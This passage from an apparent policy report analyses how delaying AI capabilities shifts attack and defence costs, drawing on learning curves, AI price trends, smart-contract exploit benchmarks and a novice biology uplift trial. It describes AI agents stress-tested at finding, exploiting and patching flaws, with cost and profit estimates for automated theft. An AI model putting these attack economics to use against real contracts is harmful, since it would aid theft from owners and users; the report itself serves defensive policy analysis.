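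Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, used shifts in demand between wartime aircraft with different strategic roles to isolate the effect of government orders on productivity. More orders raised productivity, but mostly in plants already short of capacity, which improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. If the same holds for defenders, a surge that strains their capacity would teach them more than a little extra use when they have time to spare.

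### What this means for a delay

Suppose a defence has a learning rate of 20% and its cumulative use doubles every year. After six months, or half a doubling, its cost falls by 10.6%, to 0.8^0.5 of its starting value. If attack costs stay constant, the cost-exchange ratio R rises by a factor of 1.12. Halving the defence's cost takes log(0.5)/log(0.8), or about 3.1 doublings, to reach 8.6 times the original cumulative use. At one doubling a year, this would take just over three years.

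The next table shows how far the cost of this defence would fall over a six-month delay if defenders used it more or less than expected. In the last column, time and use each account for half of the usual fall, roughly as they did in the war.

| Doublings of cumulative use in six months | Fall if only time matters | Fall if only use matters | Fall if each contributes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% | 0% | 5.4% |
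| 0.5 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 20% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 36% | 24.3% |

Sahal's identity explains why all three accounts agree in the second row, where use grows at its usual pace. Most historical data resemble that row. The first row describes a restriction that withholds the tool from defenders as well as attackers. Defenders' costs then keep falling as usual if only time matters, but do not fall at all if only use matters. In the other two rows, defenders deploy faster during a delay than they otherwise would, and under Wright's law six months of this could lower their costs as much as one or two ordinary years.

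A restriction rarely stops defenders from learning entirely. They can practise with older models, and a developer may give some of them early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. How much the others gain depends on whether experience spreads between organisations. Lafond and colleagues review studies of shipyards and memory-chip makers, which estimated mild to strong spillovers of this kind. Their own test across wartime industries found no consistent effect.

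The size of the group with access matters too. In the investment model of Way and colleagues, an expensive technology whose cost falls quickly with experience can be a poor choice when total demand is small and the best choice when demand is large. In some cases the switch between the two is abrupt. A small group of early users might therefore never use a costly new defence enough to make it competitive, even if it would become cheap in general use.

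A new defence has one advantage here, because a small amount of further use can double its total use. At a learning rate of 20%, a defence that has been used 1,000 times needs 7,600 more uses to halve its cost, while one that has been used ten million times needs another 76 million. Way and colleagues likewise find the effect of experience much harder to see in mature technologies.

During the Second World War, American factories gained far more experience with some goods than with others, relative to what they had made before. *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) puts prior production experience at 1% of wartime output for tanks and about twice wartime output for trucks. The war therefore brought 6.7 doublings of cumulative output for tanks and 0.6 for trucks. If both had a learning rate of 20%, the cost of a tank would have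 fallen by 77% and the cost of a truck by 12%. Actual learning rates varied, but consistent with this pattern, prices rose for the Quartermaster branch, which mainly bought common goods such as clothing that factories had made in quantity for decades.

Cumulative use keeps doubling quickly only if the rate of use keeps rising. If a defence starts with one year's worth of past use and its yearly use stays constant, cumulative use doubles in the first year, but the second doubling takes two more years and the third takes four. Halving the cost would then take 7.6 years, compared with 3.1 if cumulative use doubled every year. A delay is therefore most valuable if it comes early in a defence's life and defenders use the defence heavily.

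### Cost floors

A fitted curve can also suggest that a defence will keep getting cheaper forever when it might not, and coal power shows why. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, divided the cost of American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, construction, and operation and maintenance, and found that these parts behaved very differently.

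The earliest coal-fired power plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By about 1960 the average had risen to 32–34%, so a plant needed less than a tenth as much coal for the same output. The average then stayed there for half a century. The heat cycles in use had a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other parts reduced that by three-tenths. European and Japanese plants continued to improve, but in the United States the fuel saved by higher efficiency presumably did not justify a more expensive plant.

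Once efficiency stopped improving, fuel cost depended mainly on the price of coal, which had fluctuated for more than a century with no overall trend. Coal is a traded commodity, so if people could reliably predict a fall in its price, traders would sell in advance and the price would drop at once. Construction costs fell from 1902 to 1970, as one might expect of a technology, and then rose until 1990, partly because plants had to add pollution controls. McNerney and colleagues conclude that even if construction became steadily cheaper again, the fluctuating price of coal would limit how far the cost of electricity could fall.

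Wright's law can include a floor if only part of the cost falls with experience:

D = F + V × (z/z₀)^(−w)

where F is the part that stays constant and V is the starting value of the part that can fall. Suppose protecting a company costs $100, of which $40 pays for human work that does not get cheaper. After the 3.1 doublings that halve the other $60, the total is $70 instead of $50. With constant attack costs, R rises by a factor of 1.43 instead of 2. It can never rise by more than 2.5, however much experience defenders gain. The first six months of this example reduce the total by 6.3%, and later delays of the same length reduce it by less, because the constant part makes up more and more of what remains.

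An analyst with only a few early years of data would easily miss such a floor, because the falling part of the cost dominates at first and a curve without a floor fits well. It is better to list what the defender pays for and check which items have become cheaper in other uses. A floor can also move. If AI took over some of the human work in the example, that $40 would start to fall too, possibly faster than the rest.

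### Applying the curves to software and services

The technologies in these datasets are mostly chemicals, electronic hardware, energy equipment, consumer durables and food. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves and warn that it is not a representative sample of products. They also started from technologies that had improved significantly, which would have excluded a defence that never became cheaper. They left out DNA sequencing, which matters for biological defence, because they had no production data for it.

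For software, even the unit of experience is hard to choose. Suppose a company writes one security fix and installs it on a million computers. If each installation counts as a unit, cumulative use has doubled about 20 times, and a learning rate of 20% implies a 99% fall in cost. But the company learns almost nothing about writing the next fix from installing the millionth copy. If each completed fix counts as a unit, the company has gained one unit of experience. Both counts are defensible for some purposes, but they produce very different cost forecasts.

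Cheap copying can also create a curve that looks like learning. If a detection tool costs $1 million to write and almost nothing to copy, each doubling of customers halves the cost per customer, which looks like a learning rate of 50% on a chart. The saving is real, but it comes from spreading a fixed cost over more customers, and the next tool may cost another $1 million. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that monthly output had a negligible effect on cost in the wartime data once they allowed for experience and time. Scale probably matters far more in software than it did in tank factories.

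An experience curve needs a unit that stays the same over time. Nagy and colleagues required this of their data, though they acknowledged that a modern transistor performs very differently from an early one. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, but a security service keeps changing because attackers adapt to it, so the price of a scan or an alert is a poor unit. Cost data can also hide progress when quality improves. Lafond and colleagues review a study of Indian firms which found that costs in research-intensive sectors tended to rise with experience, probably because the products were getting better.

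Frequent replacement of AI models is another difficulty, because skill with one model may be of little use with the next. When Lafond and colleagues allowed for experience losing value over time, the share of progress they attributed to time tended to rise slightly. The effect could be larger for software teams that change their main tool every few months.

Prices can also mislead. Many of the historical series record prices because costs were unavailable, and a company may sell below cost to win customers. A security firm that pays a subsidised price for an AI model does spend less, but an analyst who extends that price trend is partly forecasting how long the subsidy will last.

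Several of these problems could make software defence improve faster than a factory learning curve would predict. A better general-purpose model can make many defensive tasks cheaper at once, even for teams that have never tried them. In those teams' data, the drop in cost would look like an effect of time, although it would come from the developer's research and from use in other fields. Defenders would then benefit from waiting, provided they can use the new model when it is released.

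## How fast attacks get cheaper

Attackers can use cheaper models too, so the value of a delay depends on *a*, the rate at which the attacker's cost per successful attack falls. This is a continuous yearly rate, so *a* = 0.69 means the cost halves every year. Few people have tracked the cost of attacks over time, but several groups have measured the price of AI work, which makes up a growing part of that cost.

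### The price of AI work

A restriction delays a particular capability, so the relevant price is that of a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the top models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

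Estimates vary widely for how fast AI of a fixed ability gets cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for models that reached a given test score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores Epoch AI tracked, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

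The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write long intermediate workings before they answer, so the cost of an answer may not fall when the price per token does. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used on a benchmark, which partly explains their lower figures. Their data also start later, after what may have been an unusually rapid early fall in prices, and cover almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

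Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a later Epoch AI report, also measured the cost of results. The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 47% each quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) extends this rate to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the figures from before 2023 are extrapolations.

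The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's example of a science test on which OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question, so the price fell more than 80-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at constant capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Zhu estimated this price across the whole market, whereas the other studies focused on the cheapest models that reached a score. Their faster figures are more relevant here because an attacker can buy the cheapest model that works.

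Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but withdrew the original result in the November 2026 revision. The token counts all came from one round of measurements in summer 2026, and the revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in price.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Equivalent continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model that reaches a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 2.2 to 6.8 |
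| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7-fold | 0.5 |

Prices fall fastest for abilities that only the best models have. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on a science benchmark fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article on Roodman's report, gives a quarterly decline of 66% at first and 32% after two years. A capability that a developer has just withheld is new, so its price would probably fall at one of the faster rates.

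The evidence is thin for software engineering, the kind of work closest to hacking. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its cost falls 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half.

Prices also fall in jumps. In Zhu's data, half of the total decline came in two months when cheap new models appeared. Models already on sale barely changed in price, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. A three-month delay might therefore include a large drop in attack costs or none. The five-month price drop that AISI found for hacking tasks is better treated as a single jump from an expensive closed model to a cheap open one than as a trend, which would imply a 9,000-fold yearly fall if it continued.

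### What it costs to rob a smart contract

Some of the most direct evidence on the cost of an attack comes from simulated cryptocurrency theft. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money without human approval. Its code is often public, and a flaw can let a stranger withdraw the funds, so researchers can value each exploit in dollars. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built the SCONE-bench benchmark from 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent had an hour to write a program that made a profit in a simulated copy of the blockchain.

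Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550 million in simulated funds. Because the models might have seen some of these attacks in training, the study looked separately at contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents could exploit only 2% of them, for $5,000. Xiao and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue doubled about every 1.3 months.

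That doubling time is a poor guide to attack costs. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million total from one of them, FPC, while GPT-5 took $1.1 million from it because it searched less thoroughly for other pools of money with the same weakness. If nobody had attacked FPC in 2025, it would not have been in the benchmark and the trend could look very different. The amount lost depended mainly on how much money a contract held and hardly at all on how complex its code was. Revenue also measures what an attack is worth, whereas *a* concerns what it costs.

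Token use is a closer measure of cost. Over four generations of Claude models, spanning just under six months, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. (A chart caption in the same study gives 65.8%.) At constant token prices, a fall of 70.2% every six months would make a successful run about 11 times cheaper each year, which corresponds to *a* = 2.4. This estimate is close to Roodman's figure for AI work in general, but it leaves out failed runs.

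In the study's other experiment, Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months. They kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of token, had public source code and recent trades, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. None had a known flaw. Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 a run. GPT-5 found two exploitable contracts, at a cost of $1,738 each. The exploits were worth $1,847 on average, which left an average net profit of $109.

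The $1,738 figure is a rare direct estimate of A because it includes the cost of the attacker's failures. But it is based on only two successes, so sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about $500 to $14,000. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall as attackers learn to skip unpromising contracts and as better models succeed on contracts that current models miss.

These models all date from 2025. GLM-5.3's jump on ExploitBench and its cheap Firefox exploits suggest that newer models are better at exploitation. If the price of an attempt stays the same, doubling the success rate halves the cost per success. But neither result comes from a repeat of the scan of fresh contracts, so they do not show how far the $1,738 cost has fallen.

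### Costs that AI may not lower

The $1,738 covers only computing. A criminal also has to choose targets, pay for servers and accounts that investigators cannot easily trace, turn stolen funds into spendable money and avoid arrest. AI may help with some of this, especially sorting through possible targets. But a money launderer may charge a share of the proceeds however little the hacking cost, and the risk of prison depends on the police and on the exchanges that freeze stolen funds. If laundering took 10% of the average proceeds of $1,847, the $185 fee would turn the average profit of $109 into a loss of $76.

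An exploit can also lose its value before the attacker uses it. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An independent hacker rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. Exploiting that flaw would have brought in about $2,500 at the time of the test, but nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's trading funds peaked.

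Smart contracts are unusually convenient targets because a thief can read the code in advance and a successful exploit pays at once. A ransomware gang has to get into a company's network, avoid detection and then persuade the company to pay, so computing is probably a smaller share of its costs.

As with the cost floors in defence, the total can be split into two parts:

A = F + V × exp(−vt)

where F is the part that AI does not lower, V is the starting cost of the AI work and v is the rate at which that work gets cheaper. The table assumes that AI prices fall tenfold a year and F stays constant.

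| AI's share of the attack cost at the start | Fall in total cost after 6 months | Fall in total cost after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 81% |
| 50% | 34% | 45% |
| 20% | 14% | 18% |

AI can also replace expensive human labour, but most of that saving comes as soon as AI can do the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as humans on tasks of the length that the models complete about half the time. Suppose an attack needs $10,000 of expert labour and $1,000 of other spending. Once AI can do the expert's work for $300, the cost of the attack falls from $11,000 to $1,300.

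If a restriction postpones that moment by six months and AI prices fall tenfold a year, the attack will cost $1,095 by then instead of $1,300. That is only 16% less, because the $1,000 of other spending stays the same. Attack costs would fall faster if better models also succeeded more often, since the same $1,000 would then pay for more successful attacks.

### Why a delay does not freeze attack costs

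While a developer withholds a model, the chips and methods that attackers will eventually use to run an equivalent keep improving. Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in AI prices into hardware, algorithms and competition between providers. They use an estimate that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year, and attribute a further threefold fall per year to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model designs.

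Hardware improves whatever happens to the withheld model, and the supply of computing power is growing too. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Many algorithmic gains will also carry over, because developers make them while working on unrestricted models.

Six months of hardware improvement alone would lower the cost of the AI work by 16%. Hardware and algorithmic gains together would lower it by about half, so an exploit that needed $1,738 of computing at the original arrival date would need about $840 at the delayed date. A restriction might slow the algorithmic gains somewhat, because developers cannot train small, cheap models on the outputs of a model they cannot access.

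### Three values for cyber attacks

The evidence supports only a range for *a*, and the values below are judgements. They suit delays of up to a year, because AI makes up a smaller share of the cost as its price falls.

| Value of a, per year | Fall in attack cost after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.3 | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| Middle: 0.8 | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| High: 2.5 | 46% | 71% | 92% |

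The low value is for attacks where AI work is about a fifth of the cost and other prices stay the same. The middle value is for attacks where AI work is about half of the cost, or somewhat less if better models also raise the success rate. The high value is for attacks such as scanning smart contracts, where computing is almost the whole cost. This value is close to both Roodman's price trend and the fall in tokens per exploit. At the middle value, defence costs would have to fall by a third in six months to keep R constant.

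### Biological attacks

Nobody can confidently give a comparable value for biological attacks, because estimating *a* requires the cost per success on at least two dates, and there have been too few attacks to provide it. The nearest substitute is studies of how much AI helps people in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after pre-release tests did not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

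*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not significant.

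Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If an attempt costs the same with and without AI, that interval corresponds to a cost per success between 62% lower and 35% higher with AI.

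The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Even a precise result would measure the effect of AI at only one date, so it could not show how quickly that effect grows. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would begin to show a trend in success rates. Costs would still be uncertain, because equipment, materials and months of practice do not get cheaper as fast as tokens do. Setting a to the rate at which AI work gets cheaper would therefore probably exaggerate the fall in cost. Setting it to zero would ignore the chance that a better model gets novices past a step where they used to fail.

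## When attacker and defender use the same AI tool

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI agent to find flaws. If both do and the agent gets cheaper, their costs fall together and the cost-exchange ratio R stays the same. Gervais and Zhou (2025) argue in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* that attackers could still have the advantage, because a thief keeps everything an exploit yields, while an outsider who reports the flaw receives only a small reward.

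The A1 system turns a general-purpose language model into an agent that attacks smart contracts. The agent can fetch a contract's code, read its current state and test exploits on a copy of the blockchain. A1 accepts only exploits that make a profit there. With six models from 2025, it produced working exploits for 26 of 36 contracts that thieves had already attacked. The exploits were worth $9.33 million in total, including $8.59 million from one contract.

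### The break-even model

Gervais and Zhou suppose that attackers and defenders both scan new contracts with A1, at a cost of c per scan. A share p of the contracts is exploitable, and each side has an even chance of finding a given flaw first. An attacker who wins this race takes the full value V. A defender who wins gets a bounty, a reward for reporting the flaw, worth a fraction b of V. The expected profit per scan is therefore

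Attacker: pV/2 − c

Defender: pbV/2 − c

Setting each of these to zero gives the value at which scanning breaks even:

Attacker: V = 2c/p

Defender: V = 2c/(bp)

If a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is exploitable and the bounty is 10% of the exploit's value, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and defenders when it is worth $60,000. One in 1,000 is plausible, since Xiao and colleagues found two exploitable contracts in a scan of 2,849 new ones. The $3 is slightly low, since an average run with OpenAI's o3-pro, the most successful of the six models, cost $3.59. That would raise the break-even values to about $7,200 and $72,000.

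The ratio of the defender's break-even value to the attacker's is 1/b, which is 10 for a 10% bounty. The cost of a scan cancels out, so the ratio stays at 10 however cheap scanning becomes for both sides. It falls if bounties rise or if defenders pay less per scan than attackers do. For example, if AI prices fell tenfold a year and attackers always got each price four months after defenders, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 4.6.

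R doesn't reflect this gap, because each side spends 2c/p, or $6,000, for every race it wins, so R is 1 whatever a scan costs. Attackers have the advantage because they earn more from each flaw and can therefore scan more. Gervais and Zhou point out that a thief who steals $100,000 can pay for 33,000 further scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for 3,300.

Cheaper scanning changes which contracts fall into the gap. At $3 a scan, contracts worth between $6,000 and $60,000 attract thieves but no bounty hunters. At $0.30, the range drops to $600 to $6,000, and bounty hunters have a reason to scan everything above it. The money exposed could then shrink, depending on how much small contracts hold. Within the range, though, thieves have no rivals and always win, so their true break-even value is half of what the model gives.

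### Owners instead of bounty hunters

A 10% share may describe an outsider's incentive, but a contract's owner can lose the full value. The owner can also scan the code before launch, when there is nothing to steal and no race to win. Suppose that the scan finds an existing flaw with probability s, and that a thief would otherwise have taken everything. The scan then saves p × s × V on average, and the owner breaks even at

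V = c/(ps)

If a $3 scan finds every flaw, the owner breaks even at a value of $3,000. On contracts with known flaws, o3-pro produced a working exploit in 54% of runs, and at that success rate the owner breaks even at about $5,500. A thief with the same tool and no rivals breaks even at the same value, so the tenfold gap between them disappears.

The comparison is less favourable if the money belongs mainly to users and the owner would bear only part of the loss. An owner who expects to bear half the loss breaks even only when the value at stake is twice as high. The fraction b is best understood as the share of the value that a given defender has a reason to protect, which can range from 10% for a bounty hunter to 100% for an owner who would bear the whole loss.

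The cost of human review matters more. Gervais and Zhou leave it out, which is reasonable for A1 because it tests its own exploits, but many other tools produce written reports that may contain false alarms. If reviewing each report takes $100 of an engineer's time, the owner's break-even value rises from $5,500 to about $190,000.

Owners who scan their contracts also make theft less profitable. If they find and fix half of all flaws before launch, only one contract in 2,000 remains exploitable and the attackers' break-even value doubles to $12,000. The break-even value would probably rise further, because most of the remaining flaws are ones the shared tool tends to miss.

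Scanning before launch does not protect contracts that are already running, which owners often cannot change. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 past thefts and identified an upgradeable contract in only 153 of them. If a contract is not upgradeable, an owner who finds a flaw can at best pause it or move the money. Thieves can scan the same contract again with every new model. Delaying a model's public release would help these owners only if they could use the model during the delay.

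### How late a defender can start

Gervais and Zhou also estimated how soon a defender has to start scanning once a flaw exists. For 19 past thefts, they measured the time between the flaw's introduction and its exploitation. They then ran a simulation that randomly paired these intervals with A1's running times.

In their headline figures, success falls from 86–89% when the run starts immediately to 6–21% when it starts a week late. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the higher one counts every run that finishes before the theft, while the lower one counts only those in which A1 also finds a working exploit. For o3-pro, the table separates finishing in time from finding an exploit by dividing the published joint figures by the model's 54% success rate at finding one.

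| Scan starts | A1 finishes before the theft | A1 finishes in time and finds an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 86% | 47% |
| 1 day late | 50% | 27% |
| 7 days late | 39% | 21% |

On a consistent measure, waiting a week cuts the chance of success by a little over half. Most of that loss comes on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that half of the intervals exceeded 24 days. If they had, a scan that started a week late would still finish in time in at least half of cases. A figure of 24 hours would fit the simulation, so the paper may have written "days" by mistake.

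The paper also gives two thresholds for when late scanning is profitable. According to the text, o3-pro remains profitable when scanning starts 30 days late if 0.1% of contracts are exploitable, but a figure caption gives 0.6%. The 0.1% figure cannot be right under the paper's own assumptions. Gervais and Zhou cap the revenue from an exploit at $20,000, so with 0.1% of contracts exploitable and a 21% chance of success, a scan earns at most $4.20 on average, which is less than their estimate of about $6 for its cost, including overhead.

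All of these intervals come from a time when thieves did not have A1. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that past data would no longer apply if thieves had it too. The intervals would presumably shorten, and only a scan before launch would be certain to come before an attack.

### Finding, exploiting and patching

An AI tool available to both sides may still be better at attack than defence, or the reverse. Several benchmarks separately test how well agents find flaws, exploit them and write patches that leave the software working.

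*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model found flaws worth $3,720 in rewards and patched flaws worth $14,152. With the smaller o4-mini, it patched flaws worth $14,422. Zhang and colleagues' own agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the highest exploitation success rate, at 67.5%. The dollar figures are what an honest finder or fixer could have earned, which may be far less than the damage an attack would do.

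OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. It covers 120 flaws from past smart-contract audits. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated its tests of finding and exploiting flaws with more combinations of models and agent software. The paper also tested agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models' release, so the models could not have seen them in training. The table shows the best score for each task in the three studies.

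| Test | Finding | Exploiting | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 40 software flaws | 12.5% (o3) | 67.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 90% (o3 and o4-mini) |
| Huang and colleagues, past thefts from smart contracts | 37.5% (GPT-5.5) | 43.7% (GPT-5.5) | 23.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| Peng and colleagues, EVMbench flaws | 47.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 61.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Not tested |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 new thefts | 65% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0% (all five agents) | Not tested |

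In BountyBench, the three commercial coding agents were much better at defence than attack, patching 87.5–90% of the flaws and exploiting 32.5–57.5%. But they received details of the flaw for both tasks. When they had to find a flaw themselves, the best agent succeeded in 5 of 40 cases. Attackers and defenders both need to find a flaw before they can act on it, so the agents' skill at patching helps a defender only after someone has found the flaw.

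CyberChainBench gives the opposite result, although patching agents got the most help. For finding, agents received little more than the contract's address. For exploitation, they also learned the type of flaw and the function that contained it, and for patching they could study the original attack as well. A patch had to stop that attack and still let earlier legitimate transactions through. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases but met both conditions in only 23.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of attacks, almost always by breaking the contract for everyone else, and scored 1.1%. (One of the paper's tables gives the older GPT-5.2 a patching score of 24.5%, above the headline best, while another gives it 17.5%.)

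Models also find flaws less often when the theft postdates their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of the flaws behind thefts before 2025, but only 20.9% of those behind thefts from 2025 onwards. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. At a 20.9% detection rate, an owner who scans before launch breaks even at about $14,400.

Peng and colleagues' agents often found the flaws behind the 22 new thefts but failed in all 110 attempts to exploit one. This result seems to favour defenders, but it is weak evidence of a lasting barrier to exploitation. Human thieves had exploited every one of these contracts, and the agents in Xiao and colleagues' study exploited more than half of the contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training. Peng and colleagues also gave their agents no hints and tested models from early 2026, before the large gains in exploitation that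 GLM-5.3 showed that summer.

Peng and colleagues left out patching because EVMbench's results suggested that it is easy once an agent knows the flaw. GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. That score probably differs from those in CyberChainBench because the two benchmarks test patches with different strictness and use contracts of different difficulty. EVMbench also doesn't penalise false alarms in its detection scores, so the scores are little help in estimating the review costs that could make scanning uneconomic for an owner.

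### When both sides search harder

Even if a tool is equally good for both sides, using more of it can change who benefits. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that in some kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their explanation is easiest to see with a border wall. A wall along half the border is nearly useless, because the invader walks around it, while a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as good. In software, the gaps are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not, known as zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds x and the defender finds y, each at random. The expected number of zero-days is

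x × (N − y)/N

The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws. In the last column, defenders find a tenth as many flaws as attackers, which might happen if bounties give them a tenth of the incentive.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero-days if the defender finds as many | Zero-days if the defender finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 48 |
| 75 | 19 | 69 |
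| 100 | 0 | 90 |

If attackers and defenders put in equal effort, the number of zero-days peaks when each side finds half of the flaws. The best detection score on EVMbench, 47.5%, is close to that point, so further improvement would help defenders. Opus 4.7's score on recent thefts, 20.9%, is well below it, so a better tool would help attackers first. If defenders put in only a tenth of the attackers' effort, every improvement in the tool leaves them worse off.

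The formula assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, which may have been roughly true before AI tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, and a RAND study that supports it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised automated tools might find more of the same flaws. This would favour defenders, because a defender who finds every flaw the attacker finds leaves the attacker no zero-days.

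A1's results support this suggestion. Gervais and Zhou ran o3-pro twice on each of their 36 contracts, and it produced 18 working exploits in the first round and 21 in the second. Sixteen contracts were exploited in both rounds, compared with the 10 or so expected if the rounds had been independent. If an attacker had run the first round and a defender the second, the attacker would have had two zero-days instead of the seven or eight that the formula predicts.

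An attacker can reduce this overlap by using a different tool. Other models exploited three contracts that o3-pro missed in both rounds, so defenders have a reason to run several models even if one is the best. But some flaws are hard for all of them. Four of the 22 new thefts in Peng and colleagues' study involved flaws that none of the eight agents found. If the agents' misses were independent, eight agents with these average scores would almost never all miss the same flaw.

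Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add to a program. A defender who finds most of the existing flaws gains a lasting advantage only if programmers add new ones more slowly than the defender finds them. The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, as if every user had the patch at that moment.

The pattern also doesn't apply to every kind of conflict. It holds only when defenders can cover nearly all the points an attacker might choose and when they win wherever both sides are fully prepared. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is unlikely to meet these conditions, but defence against drone swarms might.

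### Earlier access and more computing power

This section has so far assumed that both sides get the same tool at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the developers who spend most on computing should usually be ahead, and how defenders could benefit from that lead.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "access effect" for the trend Toner describes, in which a given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements in chips and algorithms also have a "performance effect", meaning that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model than before. Small developers therefore match last year's best models while the largest investors build better ones. Large developers have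 also raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap.

These developers will normally discover a dangerous capability first if they test for it, and they can use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models spread. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if both sides find 40 of 100 flaws, attackers have 24 zero-days. If the defender's newer model finds 60, attackers have 16. Even when a newer model is no better, a large developer can search more code by running more copies of it or running it faster.

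Pilz and colleagues give several exceptions, including performance ceilings, beyond which further improvement has little practical use. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by training a better one. Near a ceiling, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller developers catch up. GLM-5.3, which matches the best closed models at finding vulnerabilities on CyberGym, may be an early example.

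The effect of a ceiling on software security, however, depends on how many flaws the models still miss when they reach it. If every model could find nearly all the flaws in a program, defenders would need no lead, because attackers would have almost nothing left to discover. A ceiling at half of the flaws would be much worse, since it would remove the defender's lead at the point where zero-days are most numerous.

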